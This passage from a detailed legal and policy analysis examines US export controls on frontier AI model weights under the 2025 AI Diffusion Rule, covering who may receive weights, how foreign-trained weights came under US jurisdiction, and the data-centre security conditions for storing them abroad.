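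The preamble describes the exemption more broadly, as one for "persons employed by" such companies. The regulation refers to a definition in section 734.20, under which the employment must last at least a year. Contract staff also qualify if they have a long-term contract, work full time and only for that company, follow its schedule and sign a non-disclosure certification. A doctoral student from China on a three-month internship doesn't meet the definition, so giving her the weights would count as an export to China, for which no exception was available.

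Companies from outside the listed countries got no such relief. If a Brazilian company ran a laboratory in Boston, its American employees could handle controlled weights freely, but the company would need a licence to show the weights to a Brazilian employee there. For releases outside the United States, it could use the older and narrower provisions of section 734.20. These allow a company that already has permission to hold a technology to share it with long-term employees of other nationalities on certain conditions, which can include screening the employees for ties to arms-embargoed countries.

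Even with the exemption, carrying or sending the file abroad would still be an export, whoever did it. BIS kept the prohibition on removing the weights but gave up the power to approve each employee in advance, which leaves a large gap if the main worry is an insider who takes a copy home.

### Customers who query the model

The Bureau of Industry and Security put no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs. The regulation confirms this for one group, validated end users, in Supplement no. 10 to part 748, which lists what they may and may not do. Paragraph 7, as AGORA reproduces it, allows them to give customers access to AI models through an API and to rent out computers for inference, which means running a finished model.

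BIS added that it would prohibit such access only if it imposed "equivalent restrictions" on computing resources in the United States. A validated data centre in Poland would therefore never face stricter rules on access than one in Texas. Without this promise, customers would have had a reason to avoid the foreign data centres that BIS was trying to bring into its system.

The general definitions lead to the same result for everyone else. A customer in Nairobi who sends a question to a model in Virginia receives only an answer, so no one has exported the weights. This is also true if the provider fine-tunes a version for her on examples she uploads, as long as it keeps that version on its own servers. The answer could conceivably contain other controlled know-how, such as unpublished details of a missile part, but then the ordinary rules for that know-how would apply.

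4E091 also didn't stop a customer in Shanghai from querying the model, though the separate rules on end users and end uses in part 744 could. (In 2026 the US government would claim that access can itself be an export.) A provider that gives access can still refuse a request or close an account, but it can't take back a copy of the weights. BIS treated the risk that a customer might reconstruct the weights through the interface as a data-centre security issue.

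### Training on rented computers

A company can train a large model on chips rented from a cloud provider, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and then download the weights.

BIS first set out its position on cloud computing in an advisory opinion of January 2009. It told a provider that renting out computing power is a service that the EAR generally don't control, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. If the customer used the service to produce data and then sent the data abroad, BIS regarded the customer as the exporter. The provider still couldn't knowingly support work on weapons of mass destruction. In January 2011 BIS used the same reasoning to conclude that a provider didn't need deemed-export licences for its foreign network administrators who might come across customers' technology, because the provider wasn't the exporter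 of that technology.

If a Brazilian company rents a cluster in Virginia, trains a model past the threshold and downloads the weights to São Paulo, the download is an export. Under the 2009 guidance, the Brazilian company is the exporter and has to apply for the licence, because the US provider has only rented out computers. The duty to comply therefore fell on the Brazilian company, which BIS would find harder to reach than the US provider.

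The 2025 rule didn't reverse this guidance, but BIS added a warning for providers to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists "red flags" that should prompt a company to ask questions before going ahead. Red flag 28 covers providers that help train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed countries. BIS warns of a substantial risk that someone will export the weights without a licence, which would mean the provider had aided and abetted a violation. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

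In the preamble, BIS says it particularly had in mind US subsidiaries of foreign companies. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, even if its parent is in Shanghai. A cloud provider in Virginia that gives such a subsidiary a finished set of weights has therefore not exported them. The subsidiary could immediately send the weights to its parent, and only that transfer would be an export. In red flag 28, BIS asks the provider to consider this possible export before giving the subsidiary the weights.

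A provider would almost certainly notice a customer of this kind. A leading AI chip of 2024 might sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. To perform 10^26 operations, a customer would need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running continuously for 90 days. The provider can recognize a job this big from the size of the order, without reading the customer's data. It may not know exactly how many operations the customer used, but it can tell that the total is near the threshold.

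The provider will find it much harder to learn what the customer will do next. The customer can say that it will keep the weights in the United States and change its mind later. BIS doesn't explain how far a provider may rely on such an answer, and only encourages providers to take "additional steps" to find out where the weights will go. The customer might also never download the weights. If the Brazilian company runs its finished model from São Paulo on the rented machines in Virginia, no file leaves the country, but the company controls the weights as fully as if it had them at home, unless the provider locks it out. Opening the file remotely from São Paulo would be a transmission abroad, but running the model and receiving its answers would not.

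BIS imposed firmer limits on providers that used its validated end user programme or License Exception AIA. A validated end user couldn't train a controlled model for a customer from outside the listed countries without permission from BIS, apart from a limited amount of fine-tuning. This also applied to the company's parents and subsidiaries, and the text makes no exception for their data centres in the United States. Companies that received chips under License Exception AIA also had to certify that they wouldn't rent them out for such training. A large US cloud company that wanted to build freely abroad would thus have accepted this restriction at home, where a smaller competitor without validated status had only red flag 28 to consider.

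### How weights made abroad came under US law

Besides weights that started out in the United States, BIS wanted to control weights that foreign developers trained in their own countries. It reasoned that these posed just as great a danger, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. To cover them, it created a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l).

BIS had used a rule of this kind, which bases jurisdiction over a foreign product on the tools that went into making it, against the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. Factories in Taiwan make chips with US software and machines, so BIS required them to get a US licence before making certain chips for Huawei. In section 734.9(l), BIS applied this idea to training. The data centre takes the place of the factory, and the weights are its product. They come under the EAR if the following conditions hold:

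1. *The product is a set of weights covered by 4E091.* Published weights and models below the threshold are out from the start.
2. *A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced the weights.* The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment that is essential to production. In the preamble, it applies the term to the chips, servers and other electronics used in training.
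3. *The plant or component is subject to the EAR and falls under one of nine control-list entries.* These include 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.
4. *The weights are destined for any location in the world.* This is always true.

This list does not mention the developer's nationality. A laboratory with no American staff, investors or customers comes under the rule if it uses chips subject to US export controls, as most of the best chips are.

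The third condition makes the control on foreign weights depend on another foreign direct product rule, the one for advanced chips. Taiwanese factories make many of the leading US-designed chips. Such a chip comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is itself such a product. Until January 2025, however, this rule mainly covered chips bound for countries of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that the new worldwide licence requirement included chips covered by this rule. Without the extension, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Paris might have been outside US jurisdiction, along with any weights a French company trained on it.

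BIS didn't explain what this meant for chips already in place. Section 734.9(l) has no cut-off date, and its only test for the equipment is whether it "is subject to the EAR". A French company that bought its chips in 2023 could argue that they weren't subject to the EAR when they arrived and hadn't been moved since.

King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes the AI Diffusion Rule as covering weights produced abroad with advanced chips "made with U.S. technology or equipment". These can include chips that a Chinese company designed, if the factory used US machines. In May 2025, on the day it announced the rule's withdrawal, BIS issued guidance suggesting that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made with such technology or equipment. On that view, a Chinese developer couldn't be sure of avoiding section 734.9(l)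 by buying Chinese chips.

### A laboratory in Lyon

Suppose a French company trains a model in Lyon with 2 × 10^26 operations and doesn't publish the weights. A US company designed the chips it used, and a Taiwanese factory made them in 2025. All four conditions hold, so the weights are subject to the EAR from the day training ends.

BIS points out that the foreign direct product rule only establishes jurisdiction, and whether the company needs a licence depends on what it does next. It can keep the weights in Lyon and sell access to customers in a hundred countries without a licence. It can also let a permanent employee from China work on them, because France is a listed country. Giving a copy to another French company is an in-country transfer, and giving one to a Japanese partner is a reexport. License Exception AIA was available for both.

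A French company would need permission from BIS to send the weights of a model it trained in France to a university in Morocco, even if no American had taken any part in the project. BIS would presume denial because Morocco isn't a listed country.

It could avoid this by publishing the weights, since the exemption for published weights covered foreign developers too.

### A fine-tuned copy

A developer might try to escape the control by changing the weights. Fine-tuning alters many of them. *Quantisation*, which rounds the weights to save space, alters nearly all of them, yet the model usually works nearly as well. For example, quantising a model with 2 trillion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 4 terabytes to 1 terabyte.

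BIS closed this route with a note to section 734.9(l), under which foreign-made weights covered by 4E091 include versions that someone has trained further or modified through fine-tuning, quantisation or other techniques. BIS adds in the preamble that the equipment used for the later work does not matter. If the laboratory in Lyon trained its model on controlled chips and a partner fine-tuned it on uncontrolled ones, the new version would still be subject to the EAR.

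BIS didn't discuss models trained on uncontrolled hardware and then fine-tuned on controlled chips. The fine-tuned version is the product of controlled equipment, and the rule sets no minimum share of training that must take place on that equipment, so the text seems to cover that version, though the original model would remain outside the rule.

Weights that came from the United States are subject to the EAR as US-origin items, so section 734.9(l) isn't needed to cover them. A company that fine-tuned them abroad might claim to have made a new, foreign technology. The EAR exempt foreign technology drawn from US technology if the US part accounts for no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations, and the company first files a report. But the original weights will usually account for most of a fine-tuned model's value, so few companies could use this exemption.

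Fine-tuning can also produce an adapter, a small separate file that holds only the adjustments to the original weights. An adapter may be thousands of times smaller than the model and must be combined with the original weights to be used. Because 4E091 covers "any value learned during training", it seems to cover adapters too. A US company might therefore need a licence or an exception to email an adapter to a partner in São Paulo, even if the partner lawfully held the original weights.

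### Two companies in China

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in China on H800 chips, which the US company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The control didn't cover V3, but if another Chinese company had trained a model past the threshold on the same kind of chip and kept the weights secret, those weights would have been subject to the EAR.

The company could go on using the weights itself, since the licence requirement applies to transfers, not possession, though it might already have broken the separate chip controls to get the equipment. On paper, it would need a US licence to give a copy to another Chinese company in the same city. The change of end user would make this an in-country transfer, and section 742.6(a)(13) requires a licence for such transfers everywhere. License Exception AIA wasn't available in China, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any licence application.

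Section 734.9(l) contains a small drafting error. It refers readers to section 742.6(b)(10) for the licensing policy, but that paragraph deals with chips, and the policy for weights is in (b)(14). BIS's own copy of the regulations still contained the wrong reference on 17 August 2026. However, the preamble makes clear that BIS meant to apply the same policy to all weights under 4E091, wherever their developers had trained them.

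### Whether the claim could be made good abroad

BIS might not have been able to enforce any of this. Chips have to cross a border, but weights trained in Lyon or Hangzhou are already abroad, and a developer there can pass on a copy without using a US server, bank or shipping company. BIS would have to learn that the model existed, that it had passed the threshold and that it had been trained on the relevant kind of chips, and then discover the transfer. US officials also have limited powers in other countries. Section 734.11 of the EAR allows them to investigate and carry out checks there, but they are to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. A French court wouldn't be bound to treat a breach of the EAR as an offence, and a Chinese court would probably be unwilling to.

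A frontier developer needs more chips every year, so the United States doesn't have to seize the weights if it can stop the next delivery. BIS now required a licence or an exception for the most advanced chips everywhere, and it could put a developer that ignored the rule on the Entity List. Chip suppliers would then have to refuse the developer's orders or risk losing their own access to US technology. This kind of pressure had worked in September 2020, when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because of the foreign direct product rule, although both companies were outside the United States.

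For the laboratory in Lyon, this is a strong reply. The laboratory depends on chips that only a few suppliers can provide, and it would be foolish to lose them over one customer in Casablanca. It could comply even if it wasn't convinced that the United States had any right to make the demand. But the chip suppliers can't help with detection. They know where they delivered the hardware, but not what happens to a file that a customer later makes with it.

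The reply is weaker for the two companies in China. BIS already applied a presumption of denial to Chinese companies seeking the most advanced chips, so it had much less left to withhold. Adding such a company to the Entity List can still hurt it by cutting it off from other US goods and making foreign suppliers nervous. But a company that already relied on smuggled chips, rented foreign computers or Chinese hardware would have little reason to ask BIS before sharing its weights. The threat was weakest in China, the country BIS was most concerned about, and strongest against developers in friendly countries, whose governments BIS already trusted to prevent diversion. It would also weaken everywhere if other suppliers learned to make comparable chips without US technology.

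## Who could receive the weights and how they had to be stored

An exporter of controlled weights needed either a licence or License Exception AIA, the only exception the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made available for them. Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR requires the licence for every destination, so on paper a US company needed permission to send weights to Canada as well as to China. In practice, whether it could send them depended largely on whether it could use the exception and, if not, on how BIS would judge its application.

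### How BIS would judge an application

Under section 742.6(b)(14), license applications for weights faced a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. The section set no presumption for companies from the listed countries, so BIS could decide each of those applications on its merits.

In the preamble, BIS describes this policy twice, and the descriptions contradict each other. Its overview of the new control promises a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving these weights, because a terrorist group that got hold of a model even once might keep its capabilities permanently. A page later, BIS says that it will presume denial for destinations outside the listed countries and approval for the listed countries. This second description depends on where the weights are going, while the regulation depends on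 who receives them. The three versions give different answers in quite ordinary cases:

| Application to hold weights | Regulation | Overview in the preamble | Later passage in the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese company in Osaka | No stated presumption | Denial | Approval |
| A US company in Malaysia | No stated presumption | Denial | Denial |
| A Brazilian company's office in London | Denial | Denial | Approval |
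| A US company's laboratory in Shanghai | No stated presumption | Denial | Denial |

The regulation is the binding text, so it would normally prevail, but it produces a strange result for the Shanghai laboratory. For advanced chips, BIS presumes denial both for shipments to an arms-embargoed country and for companies from one. For weights, its presumption depends only on where the company comes from. A US company applying to keep frontier weights in Shanghai therefore faced no stated presumption, while a Polish company applying to keep them in Warsaw faced a presumption of denial. BIS would almost certainly have refused the US company anyway, and both descriptions in the preamble support a refusal.

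BIS said the presumption of denial would ensure a consistent level of scrutiny, but the licence requirement already did that, since BIS has to examine every application it receives. The presumption puts the burden of persuasion on the applicant. BIS said it would consider the risk of diversion and the end user's security, but it didn't say what level of security would be enough to overcome the presumption.

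### The conditions of License Exception AIA

Under section 740.27(a)(3), a company could send controlled weights abroad without a licence if three conditions held:

1. The recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country.
2. The recipient is located outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau.
3. The recipient will store the weights in a facility that complies with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748.

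The facility didn't have to belong to a validated end user. On 7 August 2026, the government's online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR) still showed the same three conditions under *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

An exporter shipping a large order of chips under the same exception had to obtain a signed certification from the customer and send it to BIS. An exporter of weights only had to tell the recipient which ECCN applied and keep records, so BIS would have known less about transfers of weights than about large chip shipments.

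Five transfers show how the conditions work:

| Recipient of the weights | Headquarters or ultimate parent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A US company's data centre in Britain | United States | No licence needed if the storage complies |
| The same company's data centre in Malaysia | United States | No licence needed if the storage complies |
| A start-up in Warsaw | Poland (not listed) | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
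| A bank in Zurich | Switzerland (not listed) | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Toronto | China (arms-embargoed) | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The recipient's home country matters much more than the location of the weights. The US company can use the exception in Malaysia, even though Malaysia isn't a listed country. It could also keep the weights in a data centre in Warsaw, where BIS would presumably turn down the start-up. If a German company bought the start-up, the start-up would qualify immediately with the same staff and servers, as long as its building met the storage conditions.

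The Swiss bank may well guard its computers better than the US company does, but under the exception, security counts only if the recipient is headquartered in an eligible country. Opening a branch in London wouldn't help, because the bank's headquarters would still be in Switzerland. The bank could still use the model through an API, even from a US provider's servers in Zurich, but it could no longer hold and modify the file itself. This is a real loss for a bank that doesn't want to send customer data to an outside provider.

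The Toronto subsidiary's case shows that the condition is loosely drafted. It is met if *either* the recipient *or* its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. Read literally, this means the subsidiary qualifies, because its own head office is in Canada. BIS rules this out in the preamble, which says that nobody may use the exception for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed countries. But read literally, that statement would also exclude a US company's subsidiary with its head office in Kuala Lumpur, although the regulation expressly covers companies with a US parent. The two texts make the most sense together if the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters determines whether a company qualifies.

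It is less obvious that the storage conditions apply to the data centre in Britain. In the preamble, BIS describes imposing them in "destinations that pose heightened risks of diversion", which doesn't fit Britain well. However, the general authorisation at the start of section 740.27 covers chips and the software and technology that go with them, but not weights. Only paragraph (a)(3) authorises exports of weights, and it includes the storage conditions. Perkins Coie also says the exporter must ensure compliant storage before using the exception, and mentions no exempt countries.

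### How a country got on the list

BIS listed countries whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose economies had an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests they shared with the United States. Ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. BIS didn't publish an assessment of any country, so excluded countries such as Poland and Switzerland couldn't tell which of the two criteria they had failed.

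If the government of a country outside the list gave the United States suitable security assurances, BIS could raise that country's chip allocation by up to 100 per cent. The assurances did not make it easier for the country to receive model weights, because the exception and the licensing policy both refer only to the original list.

A Polish data-centre owner could qualify as a national validated end user and receive large numbers of advanced chips, but that status didn't by itself let it store a frontier model's controlled weights in its own building. Under paragraph 8 of the supplement, validated end users could store controlled weights outside the listed countries only in facilities that a company from a listed country, such as the US, owned or operated. BIS had set the chip limits for these companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need,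 so it evidently regarded a finished frontier model as more dangerous than the equipment for making a slightly older one.

### Where companies could train

Companies could avoid a control on moving weights by training the model in the country where they want to use it. BIS addressed this in paragraph 7 of the supplement, which bars validated end users from training a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the listed countries without permission. A validated US company could train such a model in Ireland or Japan, but would need permission to train it in Malaysia or Poland.

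Because of the words "in part", companies have to plan ahead. Suppose a company performs 9 × 10^25 operations in Malaysia and finishes the model in Ireland with another 2 × 10^25. The model wasn't controlled while it was in Malaysia, but the finished one is, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and most of its training took place in a country that doesn't qualify. Moving the last stage can't fix this, so the company has to know from the beginning whether the total will pass the threshold.

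Fine-tuning is allowed anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries as long as it uses no more than 25 per cent of the original model's training operations. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Texas could use up to 5 × 10^25 to fine-tune it in Malaysia. An ordinary fine-tuning run uses a tiny fraction of that limit. BIS presumably wanted to let companies adapt a model to local languages and customers near where they served it.

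BIS doesn't say whether a company has to add up successive training runs. If a company updates the model every month with five per cent of the original operations, each run is well within the limit, but the sixth brings the total to 30 per cent, which is over it. Adding the runs up is the safer reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the limit by splitting any amount of training into small enough runs.

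Reinforcement learning is a bigger difficulty. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computation as pre-training. A stage that large is four times the limit if the pre-trained model counts as the original, and it isn't fine-tuning if the original training includes everything up to release. Either way, the company would have to do it in a listed country.

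Paragraph 7 applies only to validated end users and their parents and subsidiaries. A company without this status would have had trouble getting enough chips in Malaysia. BIS's exception for small orders covered about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips per customer per year. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, that many chips would take more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. The company could also have applied for an ordinary licence within Malaysia's allocation of about 50,000 H100s for the whole country up to 2027. A single customer with all of them could reach 10^26 operations in about two months. To prevent this, BIS would have had to attach conditions to the licence or refuse it.

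### The storage conditions: paragraph 14

Companies never had to meet the storage conditions because BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that this instruction came eight months before the deadline for complying with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. The conditions still matter because they are the US government's most detailed statement of how a private company should guard a frontier model. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, reproduces them in full.

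Paragraph 14 contains the general requirements for the data centre, most of which come from NIST 800-53 and FedRAMP. NIST 800-53 is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which range from passwords to fire protection. FedRAMP assesses cloud services before US agencies use them. Its strictest level, FedRAMP High, requires about 400 controls from the catalogue. Agencies use FedRAMP High services for their most sensitive unclassified data, such as police and health records. They keep classified data in separate systems under stricter rules.

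BIS requires security consistent with FedRAMP High and names nine further controls. They include role-based access rights, practical exercises for staff, tests of whether intruders could get past the building's physical defences, a security operations centre and round-the-clock guards at the entrances. FedRAMP High already requires a data centre to block all software except approved programs, but one of the added controls, CM-7(4), describes the opposite policy of allowing all software except banned programs. A company could satisfy both by also keeping a list of banned programs, though the list would be redundant.

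The company must also treat weights as information in the highest category of FIPS 199, a federal standard that rates how much harm would result if the wrong people read the data (*confidentiality*), someone altered it (*integrity*), or authorized users couldn't access it (*availability*). BIS set all three ratings to "high", meaning severe or catastrophic harm.

The high rating for confidentiality makes sense in a rule against theft. Integrity matters too, since someone who could alter the weights might plant hidden behaviour in the model. The availability rating is harder to explain, because a foreign data centre that loses its copy can get another from the developer. The usual way to protect availability is also to keep backups at a second site, which gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. The three ratings are standard for important government systems, and BIS may simply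 have adopted them from there.

BIS gives the same ratings to "proprietary techniques" for training advanced models. This makes sense because a rival who learns a developer's methods can get more out of its own chips. But the rating can protect only documents and code, not what an engineer remembers when she changes jobs.

The rule required an outside assessor to attest every year that the data centre complied with the NIST requirements. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and experience taking a cloud provider through certification at the High level. The company was to make the attestation available to BIS, which would have had to decide how far to rely on it.

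The physical rules are more concrete:

- The areas with the servers can't have windows.
- The site needs either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm around its perimeter with a response time of 15 minutes.
- The building must comply with three sections of the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence.
- Software and hardware must detect and defeat tampering.

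The company also needs procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS doesn't say who might seize them, but it probably meant governments, since guards and alarms already deal with burglars. The provision lets the company choose its method. A company can't keep the Malaysian police out of a building in Malaysia, but it could store the encryption keys in another country and cut off access when the police arrive, so the machines they seized wouldn't contain a usable model.

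### The storage conditions: paragraph 15

Paragraph 15 covers dangers specific to AI models. BIS first requires compliance with all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet the National Security Agency published in 2024, and with the related recommendations of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both agencies had written these documents as advice, which often leaves the reader to weigh costs and circumstances, so a company would have had to work out for itself what full compliance meant.

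Companies also have to log how people use the model, including through outside APIs and fine-tuning services. They must store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses and that hold no other organisation's data, so they can't put them on a cloud provider's shared disks. But this storage requirement can't sensibly apply to the chips that run the model. While the model answers a question from a law firm, its weights and the firm's question are in the same machine's memory. If that counted as storing the weights with another organisation's data, nobody could have offered the model to business customers from a foreign data centre, which BIS had said it wanted companies to do.

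The most original requirement limits how fast data can leave. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, "directly or indirectly", the company must determine the output rate the interface needs for its legitimate purpose and prevent it from exceeding that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the company may offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API that it has thoroughly reviewed.

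The limit is easy to calculate. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so the critical rate is

rate = size of the weights in bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds).

For a model that takes up 2.8 terabytes, this gives about 177,000 bytes per second, or 1.4 megabits per second, which is less than many home internet connections use to stream a film. An engineer who logs in to the machines from her desk would normally have a much faster connection. The company would have to slow it drastically or replace it with an API that accepts only certain commands.

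A chatbot's answers use far less data. At roughly four bytes per token, 177,000 bytes per second is about 44,000 tokens per second, enough for nearly 900 users who each receive 50 tokens per second. A popular service would exceed the limit, but it already runs through an API, so the provider would mainly have to review the API and secure it against *model extraction*, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. In 2024 a group led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini extracted one layer from each of two older OpenAI models by querying them through the public API.

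This approach relies on the size of frontier weights, the one physical property that makes them awkward to steal. BIS's version has two weaknesses. The limit applies to each interface separately, so a company with ten interfaces just under the critical rate meets the requirement, but a thief who could use all ten would have the model in 18 days. BIS also doesn't say which version of the file counts. Quantising a 4-terabyte model to 1 terabyte lowers the critical rate from about 253,000 bytes per second to 63,000. A thief who can run programs inside the data centre would shrink the file before sending it, so a careful company would use the lower figure.

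### The storage conditions: paragraph 18

Paragraph 18 covers people who can lawfully copy the weights and so don't need to break in. It requires the company to plan a vetting system for everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and to run an insider-threat programme that follows a CISA guide.

The company must also screen anyone who can enter the data centre unescorted against US sanctions lists. It should deny this access to anyone who has worked for the government, the military or an intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country, or for an organisation on the Entity List. People who have worked for other companies from those countries need additional vetting for any continuing ties.

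These checks are based on a person's career, not nationality. A Chinese citizen who has only worked for European firms passes, while a German engineer who spent two years at Huawei, which is on the Entity List, should be excluded. The exclusion for government service has no time limit and applies to every ministry, so it would cover a technician who worked for a public hospital in Iraq twenty years ago.

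The conditions don't fit well with BIS's exemption for foreign employees. A researcher who used to work at Huawei can take a permanent job at a laboratory in California and handle the weights there without a licence, but she shouldn't enter the same company's data centre in Dublin unescorted. The rule for the data centre also covers "corresponding systems", so she would go through vetting if she logged in to Dublin from California. However, BIS spells out the exclusions only for unescorted access to the data centre itself.

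### How strong this security would have been

BIS lists measures without saying which attackers they should stop. For that, we need a different kind of standard. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that the research institute RAND published in 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably withstand. They describe each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind a typical operation:

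| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
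| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular summarises a study that its chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, the study identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker. The methods range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery and tampered equipment. A data centre is only as safe as its weakest point, so a long list of controls doesn't by itself establish a security level.

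Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, harden the interfaces, prepare for disloyal insiders and hire outside experts to attack the system. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 cover much of this, and the study associates measures like the limit on output rates with its higher levels. But BIS doesn't limit the number of copies or the number of people with access, or require *confidential computing*, in which special hardware keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chips use them. As a rough comparison, a data centre that followed the three paragraphs conscientiously would probably come closest to level 3.

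This is a poor match for the danger BIS described. BIS mainly worried that countries such as China would obtain frontier models, and Chinese intelligence agencies belong at level 4 or 5. The conditions would have made theft harder and kept out most criminals, but there was no good reason to believe that a data centre in Malaysia that met them could withstand a year-long operation by a state.

BIS didn't have a much better option if it wanted to allow exports at all. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that level 5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community, so requiring it would have effectively banned exports. Level 3 also has some value against states, because it forces them to commit more people and accept a greater risk of discovery. And BIS could improve the conditions as the technology developed, without changing the rest of the exception.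 RAND (2026) has since extended the security-level framework from weights to algorithmic know-how, which BIS had already included in its FIPS 199 ratings.

### What developers said about their own security

Developers rarely describe their security in detail, partly because doing so helps attackers. Their 2025 publications suggest that BIS asked for about as much security as the better-prepared companies were already attempting.

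Anthropic gave the fullest account. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that held them, as in paragraph 15. Anthropic aimed these measures at sophisticated non-state attackers. Shortly before the release, it had narrowed its own standard to exclude insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. On RAND's scale, this is level 3 protection against outsiders but less than level 3 against insiders, whom RAND's level 3 also covers.

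xAI made a similar claim more briefly. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it described its security as sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. At OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report of July 2025, the company had introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms, kept key technology on computers without a network connection and blocked outgoing internet connections by default. The report describes measures that would also help against a state, but it doesn't say how well they would work.

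Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole industry and concerned future capabilities, so they don't show what level Google's own systems had reached.

All this information comes from the companies or from people who spoke to reporters, and outsiders can't check most of it. But although the companies had an incentive to make their security sound good, none of them claimed in these documents that it would stop a determined effort by a leading intelligence service. If their main systems in the United States couldn't withstand such an effort, their foreign data centres were unlikely to be safer.

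### No such duty at home

The AI Diffusion Rule's storage conditions applied only to exported copies. A developer that kept its weights in Virginia could have stored them on shared disks in an unguarded room with windows without violating the rule.

Much of this is because the Export Control Reform Act doesn't give BIS a general power to tell US companies how to secure their own premises. BIS could impose domestic duties only on companies that wanted something from it, as it did with the training limits for validated end users. Paragraph 8 lets validated end users store controlled weights in listed countries, including the United States, and in facilities elsewhere that meet certain conditions. The sentence ends by requiring the facility to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. This requirement most naturally applies only to facilities outside the listed countries, because it comes directly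 after the conditions for them. It is just possible that it covers every facility the sentence mentions, in which case BIS also imposed these duties on validated end users' facilities in the United States.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will go wherever it is easiest to get. Suppose a developer has one copy at home and four abroad, each with an independent five per cent chance of theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. If the storage conditions cut the risk of each foreign copy to one per cent, the total falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99^4, or about 9 per cent. Securing only the home copy instead would leave the total at about 19 per cent. But stricter conditions abroad can never bring the total below the five per cent risk at home.

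The numbers are invented, and assuming equal risks probably makes the conditions look more effective than they are. Research staff experiment with a developer's newest models long before customers use them, so the main office may have more versions of the weights, and more people with access to them, than a data centre that only runs the finished product. If the home copy has a 20 per cent chance of being stolen and each foreign copy has a one per cent chance, securing the foreign copies perfectly would lower the total risk only from 23 to 20 per cent.

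One can defend the difference in treatment on the grounds that US police and courts have full authority over a building in Virginia and no foreign government can seize it. BIS may also have wanted to make storage abroad more expensive than storage at home, since it regarded every export as adding some risk. Neither argument has much force where the threat is remote hacking, because the thief doesn't need to be near the building.

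Other lawmakers have since begun to regulate the security of model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer keeps them. European law therefore requires a US company that sells such a model in France to protect the weights on its servers in Virginia.

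## The case for licensing weights, premise by premise

BIS didn't present its case for licensing weights as a single argument. The preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule's outside supporters supply five premises for it:

1. The most capable AI models can help people make weapons, attack computer networks and repress populations.
2. Chip controls leave a gap if someone can send the finished model abroad.
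3. Rivals can't readily get an equally good model elsewhere.
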